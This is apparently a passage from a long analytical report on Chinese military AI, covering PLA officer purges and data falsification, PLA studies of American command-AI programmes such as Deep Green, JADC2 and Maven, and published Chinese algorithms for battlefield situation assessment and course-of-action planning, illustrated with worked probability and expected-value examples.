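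It can also make mistakes that a reader wouldn't. It might count an article describing American rules about a human in the loop as a statement of the PLA's own position. It would also miss a 2018 article that made the same argument as later ones but in unusual words, so if writers later settled on stock phrases, the total would rise without any change of opinion. Lim acknowledges that his numbers show how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways and are not a close reading of every article.

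His evidence also doesn't fully rebut Probasco and her colleagues. A tool that helps a weak commander judge a situation leaves the final decision with that commander, so the PLA could sincerely and consistently affirm human authority in the newspaper while buying software to help its weaker officers.

### The purges of 2026

On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Lim writes that the commission has shrunk from seven members to two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who spent his career in discipline inspection. Full generals lead only two of the five theater commands. By one estimate Lim cites, barely a fifth of the key leadership posts have permanent holders, and interim officers fill nearly half.

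Lim sees a contradiction because the PLA's newspaper calls experienced commanders irreplaceable while the PLA's leader removes them. The contradiction is a little weaker than he suggests. An article that says a human must make the final decision doesn't say which human, and Zhang's replacement would have the same authority. It is also hard to know how much the two men's experience was worth, because it came from fighting Vietnam about 40 years ago. Zhang warned in 2009 that the PLA had not fought for many years and was falling behind foreign militaries.

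The vacancies could matter more for decisions that have to go up the chain of command. If the river headquarters needs the theater command's reserve, an acting commander who expects to be replaced may be slower to release it. AI can shorten the staff work beforehand, but it can't make the commander feel secure enough to release the reserve.

### False reports as a data problem

Lim's second argument is that the purges will damage AI itself, because decision-support software will draw on the inflated reports of frightened officers.

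The damage from exaggerated reports depends on which commanders exaggerate. Suppose three brigades have 100 tanks each, of which 90, 80 and 50 work. If every commander overstates the number by ten, the software still ranks the brigades in the right order, and planners who know about the habit can subtract ten. But if only the third commander is frightened enough to lie, and reports 95, the software ranks the weakest brigade first and may give it the hardest task.

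False reports could also affect a model's training. If a unit scripts an exercise and records a victory, a model trained on that record will predict that the winning plan works. Lim doesn't identify any PLA model trained on such reports, so his claim that every fabricated exercise result becomes training data is too strong. The PLA could avoid some false reports by fitting tanks with sensors that report engine faults and fuel levels directly. An officer could tamper with the sensors, but that takes more effort than typing a false number.

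PLA writers know that poor data makes AI unreliable. Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to topics such as training data and data quality. The newspaper ran nine of them in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. One warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. That increase may reflect the CMC's new disciplinary rules more than a rise in fabrication.

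Lim found no one in these articles who connected the pressure that purges put on officers to the quality of the data AI would use. He suggests that PLA writers may not have noticed the connection, or may have noticed it and been unable to publish it, and says it's impossible to tell which from open sources. The second explanation seems much more likely, given that the CMC has condemned fabricated results and engineers have complained about bad data. It is also possible that someone has published the point and Lim missed it, because a writer making such a dangerous point would probably do it indirectly, in words that a keyword search would miss.

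### Ritual, spur and progress

Blasko argues that the self-criticism should be taken seriously because it is meant for a Chinese audience. The complaints appear mostly in Chinese, troops study them in political sessions, and the government leaves them out of its defence white papers. A government trying to make foreigners underestimate its army would presumably publish them in English. Blasko also used official self-criticism this way in *The “Two Incompatibles” and PLA Self-Assessments of Military Capability* (2013).

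Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard found the slogan "five incapables" in 163 PLA Daily articles by the end of 2018, an average of about 41 a year. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Blasko concludes from this and similar slogans that China's leaders lack confidence in the PLA and have little or no enthusiasm for fighting a modern enemy. The counts show that the leadership wants better commanders, but they don't fully support his conclusion, because nobody has said how many officers "some commanders" refers to.

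The press may also repeat these criticisms partly as ritual. According to a companion slogan, the "two inabilities", the PLA can't fight a modern war well enough and its officers can't command one well enough. The slogan goes back to Deng Xiaoping, who gave up the CMC chairmanship in 1989, and Xi revived it in 2013, when the PLA was far stronger. It is a poor measure of ability because it stayed the same while the PLA improved so much. By early 2015 the PLA Daily was also warning about the "problem show" (问题秀), in which units reported familiar problems to impress their superiors.

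The Pentagon's annual report on the PLA expected publicly admitted shortcomings, such as those in the slogans, to "guide and accelerate" modernization, according to Taipei Times (2023). Kania makes a similar point about commanders, describing a surge of training after 2015, including exercises against specialised "blue" forces that play the enemy, efforts to improve junior commanders' decision-making, and a revised curriculum at the National Defense University. PLA writers still say the PLA hasn't "fully resolved" the five incapables, but Kania argues that a decade of progress "should not be dismissed".

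She is probably right, though her examples show effort more clearly than results. Reports of specific failures are more informative. In 2018 a battalion commander with the newest Type 99A tanks lost an exercise and explained that his unit had studied only older tanks and didn't fully understand the new ones. He could fix that with practice, but a commander who received AI software without similar practice might lose for the same reason.

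Training can't remove all the obstacles either. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, a German study, finds that Xi's centralization of power conflicts with the PLA's own doctrine of mission command, in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. In January 2019 the CMC issued guidance meant to protect the careers of officers who make honest mistakes while showing initiative, but it is hard to know how many officers still rely on it after the purges.

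Kania wrote in June 2025, before the investigations of Zhang and Liu, but their removal doesn't undo the training of officers far below them. SWP expects the PLA to achieve joint operations only after a generational change among its commanders. A lieutenant who was 25 when the five incapables appeared is now about 36, roughly old enough to command a battalion, and has trained under these reforms for a decade. That officer may well be better than the 2015 commanders at deciding alone, but still needs permission from generals whose positions are insecure.

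## Foreign case studies: how the PLA reads American command AI

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so its researchers learn about modern command largely from other armies, above all the American one. For years, several of them studied Deep Green, an American programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, invited bids for it in 2007. The name plays on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

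### How Deep Green was supposed to work

Colonel John Surdu, who ran Deep Green, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overtook a plan before anyone could carry it out. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* describes his alternative, in which a staff would keep preparing options throughout the battle instead of planning first and fighting afterwards, and software would work out where each option might lead. Surdu defined surprise as a commander having no options left, and he expected Deep Green to make that much rarer.

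At the river, the commander would sketch a plan on a screen and explain it aloud. The Commander's Associate, one of the system's three main components, would turn both into a detailed plan for a brigade.

Blitzkrieg would then simulate that plan against the enemy's options. Surdu complained that most combat models favoured the middle of the statistical curve, giving staff a range of casualty figures around one typical result. He wanted outcomes that differed in kind, such as the column forcing a crossing, the column breaking off and the reserve having to decide whether to chase it, or both sides losing heavily and withdrawing.

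Crystal Ball would compare these futures with reports from the real battle. It would update their likelihoods, discard any that had become very improbable, and prompt the commander for new options when a bad future was becoming more likely.

The software has to discard futures because they multiply quickly. If each side has three options and each of the nine pairings can end in three ways, there are 27 futures after one round of decisions, 729 after two and 19,683 after three. But discarding futures is risky against an enemy who deceives. If Crystal Ball dropped the feint at the river as improbable, it would never prompt anyone to plan a defense of the north.

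The programme first aimed to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes, and eventually in three. The river staff had 15 minutes, so the first version would have been too slow to help them. The final version would have left them 12 minutes to think. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) adds that the system might use extra computers when a problem was too hard or the situation too dire.

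DARPA was fairly cautious about letting the machine propose plans. "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action," it wrote in the solicitation, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*. The agency would fund only modest work on generating options automatically, mostly "clever mutations" of plans that people had drawn up. Some PLA authors now want algorithms to have a much larger role.

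### Why DARPA cut it back

The defence companies BAE Systems and SAIC won contracts worth $5.2 million and $6.6 million to develop full versions of the system. After the first two phases, DARPA was still funding the speech and sketch interface. Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution* reports a $1.8 million contract to fit it into existing command systems. The complete forecasting system never became standard army equipment.

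It's unclear why the interface survived and the forecasting didn't. Predicting battles may have proved too hard. Surdu had expected the most trouble in getting software to understand a commander's plan from a collection of symbols, which he said nobody had tried before, so he may have been worried about the wrong component. But the interface could also have survived because any staff that draws on maps can use it, even if the predictions are poor.

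Defense Industry Daily had warned at the start that very few DARPA projects achieve all their goals, and that the agency could claim success if some parts reached current systems. It also noted that nearly every earlier system of this type had either failed to help commanders or become a crutch or a distraction.

### What PLA researchers took from Deep Green

PLA engineers were still studying the design several years later. Zhou, Huang and Huang (2013), all at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, analysed its architecture and key technology in *A Study on Impact of "Deep Green" on Command and Control*. They described Deep Green as an innovative way to put simulation inside a command system, so that a staff could use it during operations. Their stated purpose was to provide inspiration and reference for a decision-support system "of ours".

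Guo, He and colleagues (2016) at the PLA's National Defense University were more critical. In *Challenges and trends in intelligent military information system*, they used Deep Green as their main example of what intelligent command systems still lacked. They thought the bottleneck was getting machines to understand, reason and decide.

This resembles the claim that a battlefield is too hard to model, but the two problems have different remedies. Better data would fix a simulation that gets the column's speed wrong or underestimates how long a river crossing takes. But a simulation might get every number right and still not recognise a feint. Guo's group was more worried about failures of understanding, and proposed deep learning, in which a neural network learns patterns from many examples. They tried it on data from their university's wargames and reported initial success in assessing threats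 and judging which side had the advantage.

Their diagnosis doesn't quite fit the American programme. Surdu wanted people to generate the options and make the decisions, so the machine's inability to decide was a failure only by the standards of researchers who wanted more from it. They submitted the paper in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and that match may have shaped their view of Deep Green as much as anything DARPA did.

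The remedy also suited one of the authors, Hu Xiaofeng, whose XOD design drew on Qian's workshop hall. Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If command software needs to learn from wargames, his university already has the material to train it. Hu may well have been right about the remedy, but a logistics officer reading the same American documents would probably have drawn a different lesson.

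### Mosaic warfare and JADC2

American planners later put more of their effort into connecting forces, and the PLA tracked that work too. A recent example is 人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系 ("AI is reshaping the command-support system of modern war"), a survey of foreign command AI by Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College. The PLA Daily and its website, China Military Online, published it on 12 October 2026.

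Mosaic warfare is a DARPA idea from 2017. A commander would combine many small, cheaper units, like tiles in a mosaic, instead of relying on a few expensive ships and aircraft that each do many jobs, and would recombine the units when some were lost. In the coastal example, suppose 12 small radars that each find one target an hour replace the three large ones. If one radar is lost, the force loses a twelfth of its contacts instead of a third. But with four batteries there are 48 possible links between a radar and a battery, up from 12, so the commander needs software to manage them.

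Mosaic warfare is awkward for PLA theorists because they plan to win by hitting a few key nodes, and a mosaic force is meant to have none. Li and Ji don't mention it by name or discuss how to counter it, but they admire similar forces. They write that American software called AMORPHOUS coordinated different types of drone in the conflict with Iran, and that the drones scouted, jammed and attacked without depending on large carrier platforms. They also expect dispersed command networks that survive damage and repair themselves to become standard. So they would copy the Americans on this point, but they don't explain how such networks would affect the PLA's own theory of victory.

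Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. A navy radar could then find a target for an army missile battery without the report passing through several headquarters. JADC2 began as several programmes because the US Army, Navy and Air Force each built their own part. The nearest Chinese counterpart is multi-domain precision warfare.

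The Air Force tests AI for its part of JADC2 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Li and Ji open with the fifth of these experiments, which tested whether AI could process large amounts of battlefield data, suggest actions and help commanders decide. They don't name JADC2, but they describe the problems it is supposed to solve, such as barriers between services, orders that pass down level by level, and overloaded commanders. They recommend opening channels so that data from every part of the battle can move quickly, which is much the same goal as JADC2's.

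In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, the American analysts Bassler and Noon (2021) compared JADC2 with intelligentization and thought the two might end in parity. They expected any American advantage to come from mission command. Li and Ji say little about mission command. They want AI to free commanders for high-level judgments and key decisions, but they don't discuss how much authority a junior officer should have when the network fails.

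### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video automatically. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir largely built, grew out of that project. The system puts reports from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them to weapons.

Li and Ji mention Maven only once, as the command platform that now includes a tool from the American company Dataminr, whose AI agents analyse public information. They see this as part of an American shift from single algorithms to systems that combine agents, data platforms and large language models. Their other example is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon project that offers generative AI for analysing intelligence, reading images and writing documents at different levels of secrecy.

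This is a reasonable account of Maven's direction, since the program did grow from labelling video into a system that staffs use to manage targets. But adding a tool to Maven doesn't show that it works well there. If the tool sends a staff 200 alerts a day and 190 are irrelevant, it has created more work. Li and Ji don't report how often such tools are wrong or whether officers trust them. They also don't propose building a Chinese equivalent of Maven or suggest how to deceive the American system.

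Li and Ji say less about the Iran campaign than it seems to deserve. An April 2026 commentary in the same newspaper had already used the American and Israeli air campaign to argue for the value of military AI. In October, Li and Ji add two examples. The first is AMORPHOUS, for which they give no date or unit. The second comes from reports that Israel hacked Iran's traffic cameras years in advance and used AI to learn the routines of Iranian officials, which helped Israel kill those officials.

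Neither example shows AI planning a campaign, and nor do the manhunts in Wu Mingxi's book. To plan one, software would have to decide which air defences to destroy first, which aircraft to send on which night, and what to save for later. A PLA officer could not learn from the article whether AI had improved the overall plan.

### How accurate are the readings?

Li and Ji are often careful about the status of individual projects. They describe NATO's work with Lattice, a command platform made by the American company Anduril, as a nine-month test. They note that Japan's "AI staff officer", a set of cooperating agents that Fujitsu is developing, has a budget of about 100 million yen and is due before 2028.

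Their general claims go further than these examples. They call the Nellis experiment a typical case of AI becoming deeply embedded in war, although militaries run experiments to find out whether something works. They write that AI has already gone from an auxiliary tool to the core engine of command support. They also credit GIS Arta, a Ukrainian system, with generating several counterattack plans by itself. Most accounts describe it only as software that assigns a reported target to a suitable gun nearby.

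The article doesn't mention any American delays, and Li and Ji seem more alert to what could go wrong with a working system than to the chance that it won't be delivered. They note the controversy over the risk to civilians from Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza as suspected militants and produced target lists. They also warn that when algorithms judge the results of a strike, their speed magnifies the harm from a mistake, so human checks and a traceable chain of responsibility have to develop alongside them.

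Guo's group did look for shortcomings in an American programme, probably because they wanted to build something and needed to know what was missing. A newspaper survey of foreign armies is meant to show officers that others are moving fast, and a list of late deliveries would weaken that message.

PLA readers also depend on what Americans publish. Kania (2017) found in *Battlefield Singularity* that PLA researchers had closely studied the English-language material on Deep Green. Much of that material comes from the beginning of the programme, when DARPA was explaining its goals to bidders and the press. Far less covers how the programme ended, so an officer who read everything available would still learn more about what the system was for than about how well it worked.

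### Weak evidence of Chinese programmes

These studies are more informative about their authors than about foreign systems. Li and Ji complain that intelligence sits in separate stores, that staffs sort it slowly by hand and that services don't cooperate. They attribute this to traditional warfare in general, but they are writing for PLA officers, who would recognise these problems. Describing a foreign solution can be a safe way to raise a domestic problem, particularly when criticising superiors is dangerous. Their choice of examples also shows their concerns. They introduce the Japanese project as something to be wary of, although it is small by military standards.

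It is much harder to infer a Chinese programme from a Chinese study of a foreign one, because armies study each other for many reasons. The US Army, for example, describes systems confrontation in detail so that the opponents in its exercises can imitate it, which doesn't mean that American brigades will fight that way. Kania suggested that the PLA's interest in Deep Green meant it "could pursue the development of a comparable system". That was a sensible inference in 2017, and Chinese engineers have since published planning algorithms of their own.

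The PLA might build something different even if it wanted to copy an American system. Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, expects the PLA's approach to diverge from parallel American initiatives because of its strategic culture and organisation. Deep Green relied on a brigade commander to think up many options and choose between them. In a PLA brigade, the party committee and the headquarters above would have a say in that choice, so PLA designers might want software that checks a plan against orders from above.

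A close resemblance to Deep Green wouldn't prove that a Chinese system was copied from it. Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology began working on more intelligent command systems in 2006, according to Kania, a year before DARPA asked for bids on Deep Green. Like American staffs, Chinese staffs had too much information and too little time, and Liu could have noticed this without an American programme.

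## Published algorithms: recognising and assessing the battlefield situation

Guo and colleagues studied Deep Green and concluded that machines' weak understanding was limiting command software. Chinese engineers have since published extensively on the problem, mostly under the heading of situation awareness.

*Multi-Target Behavior and Intent Prediction Under Incomplete Perception* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard division of situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. At the river, perception means finding 30 armoured vehicles and measuring their position and speed. Comprehension means working out what kind of unit they are and why they are there. Projection means using that assessment to estimate when they will reach the crossing and what they will do next, so a mistake in comprehension carries over into the projection.

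### Why understanding is harder than detection

Hu Xiaofeng, a wargame designer at the PLA's National Defense University and one of Guo's co-authors, has worked on this for years. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *From Situation Cognition Stepped into Situation Intelligent Cognition*, modelled a commander's grasp of a situation separately from a machine's and analysed five key problems that engineers still had to solve. Hu and Qi (2021), in *Intelligent Wargaming System*, called the modelling of cognition the most significant feature of an intelligent wargame and discussed the difficulties it creates for designers. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method Based on Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, report that Hu's group sees two main obstacles, getting or generating enough data and simulating how people think and decide.

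The difference becomes clear when an engineer trains the software. Anyone can label a photograph of a tank in a few seconds, and nearly everyone will agree on the label, but labelling the column's purpose requires knowing the enemy's plan. The best evidence may be far from the column, like the quiet in the north, or it may be the absence of something. Two experienced officers could disagree about the same map and might never find out who was right.

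A more practical reason is the mass of data that Dong Jianmin wrote about in 2019. *Artificial intelligence technology in battlefield situation awareness* (2022) attributes the difficulty of understanding the battlefield situation to this mass of data, and the difficulty of predicting it to the speed at which the data change. The paper came from the Early Warning Academy in Wuhan, which trains the PLA's radar officers, but it appeared in the proceedings of a symposium on vehicle emissions, so its reviewers may not have known much about radar.

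Detection is still difficult. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that their authors worried about high-end sensors and about collecting, managing and analysing military data. Bresnick counted a recommendation as a sign of a shortcoming, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable, but it may make the list of problems somewhat longer than the authors intended.

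### Data fusion and stored knowledge

Data fusion combines reports from several sensors into one list of objects, each with a position, a type and a level of confidence. Suppose a radar and a drone place the column 850 metres apart, and the radar's typical error is four times the drone's. The standard calculation gives the drone's report 16 times the weight, so it puts the column 50 metres from where the drone reported it. The software must first determine whether both reports refer to the same column, which is often the harder step. Engineers usually test such programs on simulated tracks with added noise and measure the remaining error in metres.

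Chinese work on information fusion draws heavily on a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US military panel. The model covers individual objects first, then the relations between them, then their likely consequences. These steps roughly match the three tasks of situation awareness. *Application and Development Trend of Information Fusion for Battlefield Situation Awareness* (Huang, Fang and Weng, 2024) cites a well-known revision of the model.

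Combining judgements about what an object is doing requires a different calculation. In evidence theory, each source can leave part of its belief unassigned. For example, the drone's software might assign 75 per cent to an attack and leave 25 per cent as "don't know", while a radio intercept assigns 50 per cent to a feint and leaves the rest open. The usual rule multiplies the two sources' figures together, discards the share in which they contradict each other, and rescales the rest. The result is 60 per cent for an attack, 20 per cent for a feint and 20 per cent for "don't know". The last figure shows a commander how much the software is missing, but the result does not show how strongly the sources disagreed.

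A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "river crossing – requires – bridging equipment". The software matches detected objects against the graph and suggests what unit they belong to or what they are for, along with the links that support the suggestion. The PLA has long been interested in software based on stored expertise. An article published by Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense traces early proposals to use expert systems in military operations research to the 1980s and 1990s.

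*Situation assessment based on cognitive maps and intuitionistic fuzzy reasoning* (Li, Duanmu and colleagues, 2012) describes a related method from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University. A cognitive map is a diagram of factors, with arrows showing how they influence one another. In this version, a statement gets one score for the evidence in its favour and another for the evidence against, and any remainder is treated as hesitation. The researchers checked the method on a worked example, which can show that it gives sensible answers but gives little indication of how often they would be right.

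These methods are easy to inspect, but Ma and colleagues think the rule-based ones generalise poorly when there are many targets and the situation keeps changing. For example, the rule about bridging equipment fails if the enemy has amphibious vehicles.

### Estimating what the enemy intends

Bayesian methods start with a prior estimate and revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose the river staff thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the column is the main attack, and this time a drone does see bridging equipment. Past experience suggests that the equipment shows up before 80 per cent of main attacks and 20 per cent of feints. Out of 100 such columns, 30 would be main attacks, 24 of them with the equipment, and 70 would be feints, 14 with the equipment. So 24 of the 38 columns with bridging equipment would be main attacks, and the estimate rises to about 63 per cent.

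Suppose the enemy knows what the drone is looking for and sends bridging equipment with 70 per cent of its feints. Then 49 feints have it, and only 24 of the 73 columns with bridging equipment are main attacks, or about 33 per cent, so the sighting barely changes the estimate. Software that still uses the old figure of 20 per cent will report 63 per cent, and checking its arithmetic will not reveal the mistake.

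A second clue can make this worse. Suppose the staff intercepts orders for a crossing, and the software gives them the same 80 and 20 per cent likelihoods and treats them as independent evidence. Its estimate then rises to 87 per cent. But if the enemy always sends the orders and the equipment together, the second clue adds no information and the estimate should stay at 33 per cent.

Someone has to supply these likelihoods, and there may be no records of a particular enemy's feints from which to estimate them. With a neural network, no one has to write the likelihoods down, because it learns from labelled examples, but those examples must contain the same information.

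Ma's group, at two civilian institutions in Nantong, generated examples by simulating five targets (tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery) moving along a real road network in 40 one-hour scenarios. Experts labelled the targets' intentions in five categories. The neural network takes as input each target's position, speed, acceleration and heading in 30-second segments, along with a threat score based on the target's weapons, range and movement. Artillery, for instance, stays threatening at long range, while the threat from an armoured vehicle falls quickly with distance. The network outputs a probability for each intention.

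On test data the network was 92.9 per cent accurate, compared with 91.5 for the best of four other models and 88.5 for a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the kind of update described above as time passes. When the researchers deleted part of the data, accuracy fell to 89.5 per cent, against 87.5 for the best alternative. The program fills a gap by first projecting the target's last known motion, then relying more on similar past tracks as the gap lengthens, and entirely on them after 15 seconds. Without this step, accuracy on the incomplete data dropped to 74.8 per cent, so it seems to be the most useful part of the design.

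The lead over the other models is less impressive, because 15 per cent of 40 scenarios is only six. The published pseudocode also draws its training batches from all three sets of data, including the test set. That may be careless notation, but if the program really did this, the model would have been trained on the test answers. The researchers deleted data at random, whereas an enemy would try to disappear just before doing something important.

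Chen's group, at Chongqing University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained its program, WarGraph, on 108 matches that people played in 2021 on a land-warfare platform called MiaoSuan, instead of on simulated targets. WarGraph represents each moment as a set of graphs showing which map cells are visible from one another, where the units are, which units have spotted each other and which are firing. A second network tracks how these graphs change over 1,800 time steps and classifies the match by which side won.

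WarGraph reached 90.91 per cent accuracy, against 81.82 per cent for the best alternatives. The researchers held back a fifth of the matches for testing, so WarGraph got about 20 out of 22 right, compared with 18 for the alternatives. It also scored 81.82 per cent in some of the many settings they tried, so the gain could easily be luck. Its input is the record of the whole match, which makes its task closer to judging a finished game than to forecasting one. It may be more useful for reviewing games, since it marks the moments that most influenced its answer.

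For *Cue-Grounded Flight-Intent Understanding from Cinematic Air-Combat Scenes*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 3,958 short clips from Chinese air-combat films and television dramas instead of using simulations or games. Several of the researchers work at the Chengdu institute of AVIC, the state aircraft maker. They start from much the same idea as Hu, that a maneuver's purpose can't be read from motion alone because the same maneuver can serve different purposes. They adapted Qwen2.5-Omni, a Chinese model that handles video, sound and text, to sort the clips into 26 categories and explain its choices.

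The adapted model was right on 89.6 per cent of the test clips, compared with 74.2 per cent for the original model and 82.3 per cent for a standard adaptation. Another model, InternVL3, reached 84.5 per cent without any adaptation. When given only pictures, the adapted model was right on 61.5 per cent. This supports the point about context, but much of the context came from dialogue, engine noise and views inside the cockpit, which usually wouldn't be available when observing an enemy aircraft. Many of the categories, such as maintenance and briefings, aren't enemy intentions.

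### Language models that summarise reports

Language models could help staff who have too many reports to read. Staff would feed messages, transcripts and sensor logs into the model, which would summarise them briefly or answer questions about them. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the American security company Recorded Future, describes a 2023 prediction in PLA Daily that ChatGPT would automatically combine battlefield intelligence into a situation report.

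According to Haver, a team from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities adapted Meta's Llama model for open-source intelligence in 2024. The team claimed that its model could support analysis, planning and command decisions, but wrote in the same article that existing language models had serious problems with hallucination (fluent but false statements) and were unsuitable for direct use in this field.

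A PLA Daily article from August 2024 argued that large models can write intelligence briefs and pick out the main points but, like encyclopedias, can't replace up-to-date intelligence. At the river, a model might be able to describe exactly how an armoured brigade crosses water but have no information that this one stopped in a wood ten minutes ago. Feeding it live reports would solve much of that problem, but the model could still misinterpret them.

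Testing a summary for this is hard. Engineers often measure how closely generated text overlaps with a version written or checked by people, as Xiang and colleagues did with their model's explanations. A summary with "the column has bridging equipment" in place of "the column has no bridging equipment" would score very well. Xiang's group also had people check whether the cues in 100 explanations were visible or audible in the clips, which is slower but much more informative.

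### Games in place of combat data

All these programs need examples, and the PLA has few from real combat. According to Haver, researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained in 2023 that they lacked enough text to train models for defence technology intelligence, and that secrecy made the best material difficult to use. The shortage extends beyond China. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), working in India, reported 93 per cent accuracy in predicting the intentions of aircraft, but they had to generate their own data because they found no public set.

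Wargames are the obvious substitute. Pan, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *兵棋推演态势认知的态势数学表达方法*, published 260,000 samples that a program had cut from records of army tactical games. Slices of the same game resemble each other, so such a set is less varied than its size suggests. Chen's 194,400 time steps, for example, come from only 108 matches.

High accuracy on simulated data may only show that a program has learned its designers' assumptions. If every simulated feint lacks bridging equipment, a network will score well and then fail against the enemy in the worked example. Games between people are better evidence because the players are trying to win and may deceive each other. But the players risk nothing and may learn to exploit the game's rules. Real records have faults too, especially if units falsify their reports.

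Xiong and Li (2025) write in *Digital twin battlefield* that current combat simulations are slow to interpret the situation and can't update their physical models. They propose a digital copy of the battlefield that changes as new data arrive. The copy would help more in determining the column's speed than its purpose, because no sensor measures purpose.

Performance on unfamiliar tactics is a better guide to what would happen in war. *AeroIntent* (2026), a benchmark for recognising what drones are trying to do, tests programs on ways of flying a mission that were not in their training data. The best program was right 71.56 per cent of the time, and the best one using only radar tracks was right 67.85 per cent of the time. Results varied by about five percentage points between runs, so that ranking is uncertain. The tasks differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Ma's 92.9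 per cent, but they suggest how much accuracy might depend on having seen the enemy's methods before.

Even these unfamiliar tactics were not necessarily designed to fool the software. Ma and colleagues list deception, camouflage and opponents who quickly change their strategy among the difficulties of their field. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have warned that fake images and video could corrupt open-source intelligence. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, 張 urges Taiwan's navy to defeat the PLA's AI with polluted data and tactical lures. He claims that PLA systems can fill in missing parts of the picture well enough to expose hidden Taiwanese forces, which goes considerably beyond what the published tests support. His proposal would also make a good test, in which one team studies the program and then designs feints to fool it.

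## Published algorithms: generating and comparing courses of action

Once a staff has judged what the enemy is doing, it has to decide how to respond. Chinese engineers have published many programs that draft plans, or courses of action, and rank them for a commander. In the article that Сизов describes, Major General Zhu wants algorithms to produce optimal plans. But a plan can only be optimal for the problem as engineers have stated it, and they have to leave a lot out before a computer can solve it.

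### Stating the problem

A planning problem includes a mission, the forces available, limits on what they can do, the enemy's possible responses and a measure of success. In its general form, the software looks for the plan with the highest expected value:

V(a) = Σₛ Σₑ p(s) × q(e | a, s) × U(a, s, e), subject to gᵢ(a) ≤ bᵢ for every i

- a is a plan, which gives the available forces their tasks, routes and times.
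- s is a possible situation, such as the column at the river being a feint, and p(s) is its probability.
- e is an enemy response, and q(e | a, s) is its probability if the PLA carries out plan a in situation s.
- U(a, s, e) is a score for how well the mission would then go.
- gᵢ(a) is how much of resource i (fuel, missiles or time, for example) the plan uses, and bᵢ is how much there is.
- V(a) is the average score over all situations and responses, weighted by their probabilities.

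Engineers often solve a narrower problem, such as which missile should engage which target. In *Multi-missile Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Algorithm Based on Particle Swarm Optimization*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided an air defence battle into stages so that the software could reassign missiles as the situation changed. Their constraints include the time window for switching to a new target, and they measure success by weighing the chance of interception against the missiles used.

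Suppose hitting an incoming aircraft is worth 10 points, each missile fired subtracts 1 point, and each missile has an independent 70 per cent chance of hitting. The first missile adds 7 points of expected value, the second 2.1 and the third 0.63, so the software fires two. If an engineer had set the penalty at half a point, the software would fire three. The air defence commander might not know about this setting, though it affects how fast the stockpile runs down.

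### How a ranking can change

Suppose the river staff has two plans for the reserve, scored out of ten. Plan A sends all of it down the main road, and scores 9 if the road is open and 2 if it is blocked. Plan B splits it between the road and a slower track, and scores 6 if the road is open and 5 if it is blocked.

If the software estimates a 60 per cent chance that the road is open, A's expected value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 and B's is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6, so A ranks first. At 50 per cent both plans score 5.5, and below that B ranks first. A modest error in the situation estimate can therefore reverse the ranking even when the planning software works correctly. A commander who sees only the ranking can't tell how close the scores were.

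The choice also depends on the decision rule. A commander who compares worst cases would choose B at any of these probabilities, because its worst score is 5 and A's is 2. One who wants to minimize regret, the points lost by not picking the better plan, would have no preference, since each plan could turn out 3 points worse than the other. Expected value makes sense for a force that will face many similar choices and can absorb a bad result. If losing the reserve would lose the campaign, the worst case deserves more weight. An engineer who builds one of these rules into the software makes that judgment for the commander.

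The staff could also send a drone to look at the road, then choose A if the road is open and B if it is blocked. The expected score would be 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4. That is 1.2 points higher than choosing A now, so waiting for the drone is worthwhile unless the delay lowers the score by more than that. Software that only compares A with B would leave out this option.

This calculation treats whether the road is blocked as a matter of chance. An enemy that can block it at will should do so, because that lowers the PLA's score under both plans. Plan A then scores 2 and plan B scores 5, and the 60 per cent estimate no longer matters.

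### Rules, past cases and smaller tasks

The oldest way to generate a plan is to write rules for it. In a finite state machine, a unit is always in one state, such as advancing, and a rule switches it to another, such as taking cover, when it comes under fire. A behaviour tree arranges such rules in branches, which the program checks in order. Both are quick and easy to inspect, but an expert has to foresee each situation. In *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticise traditional wargame agents because they adapt poorly, use simple strategies and cost a lot to build.

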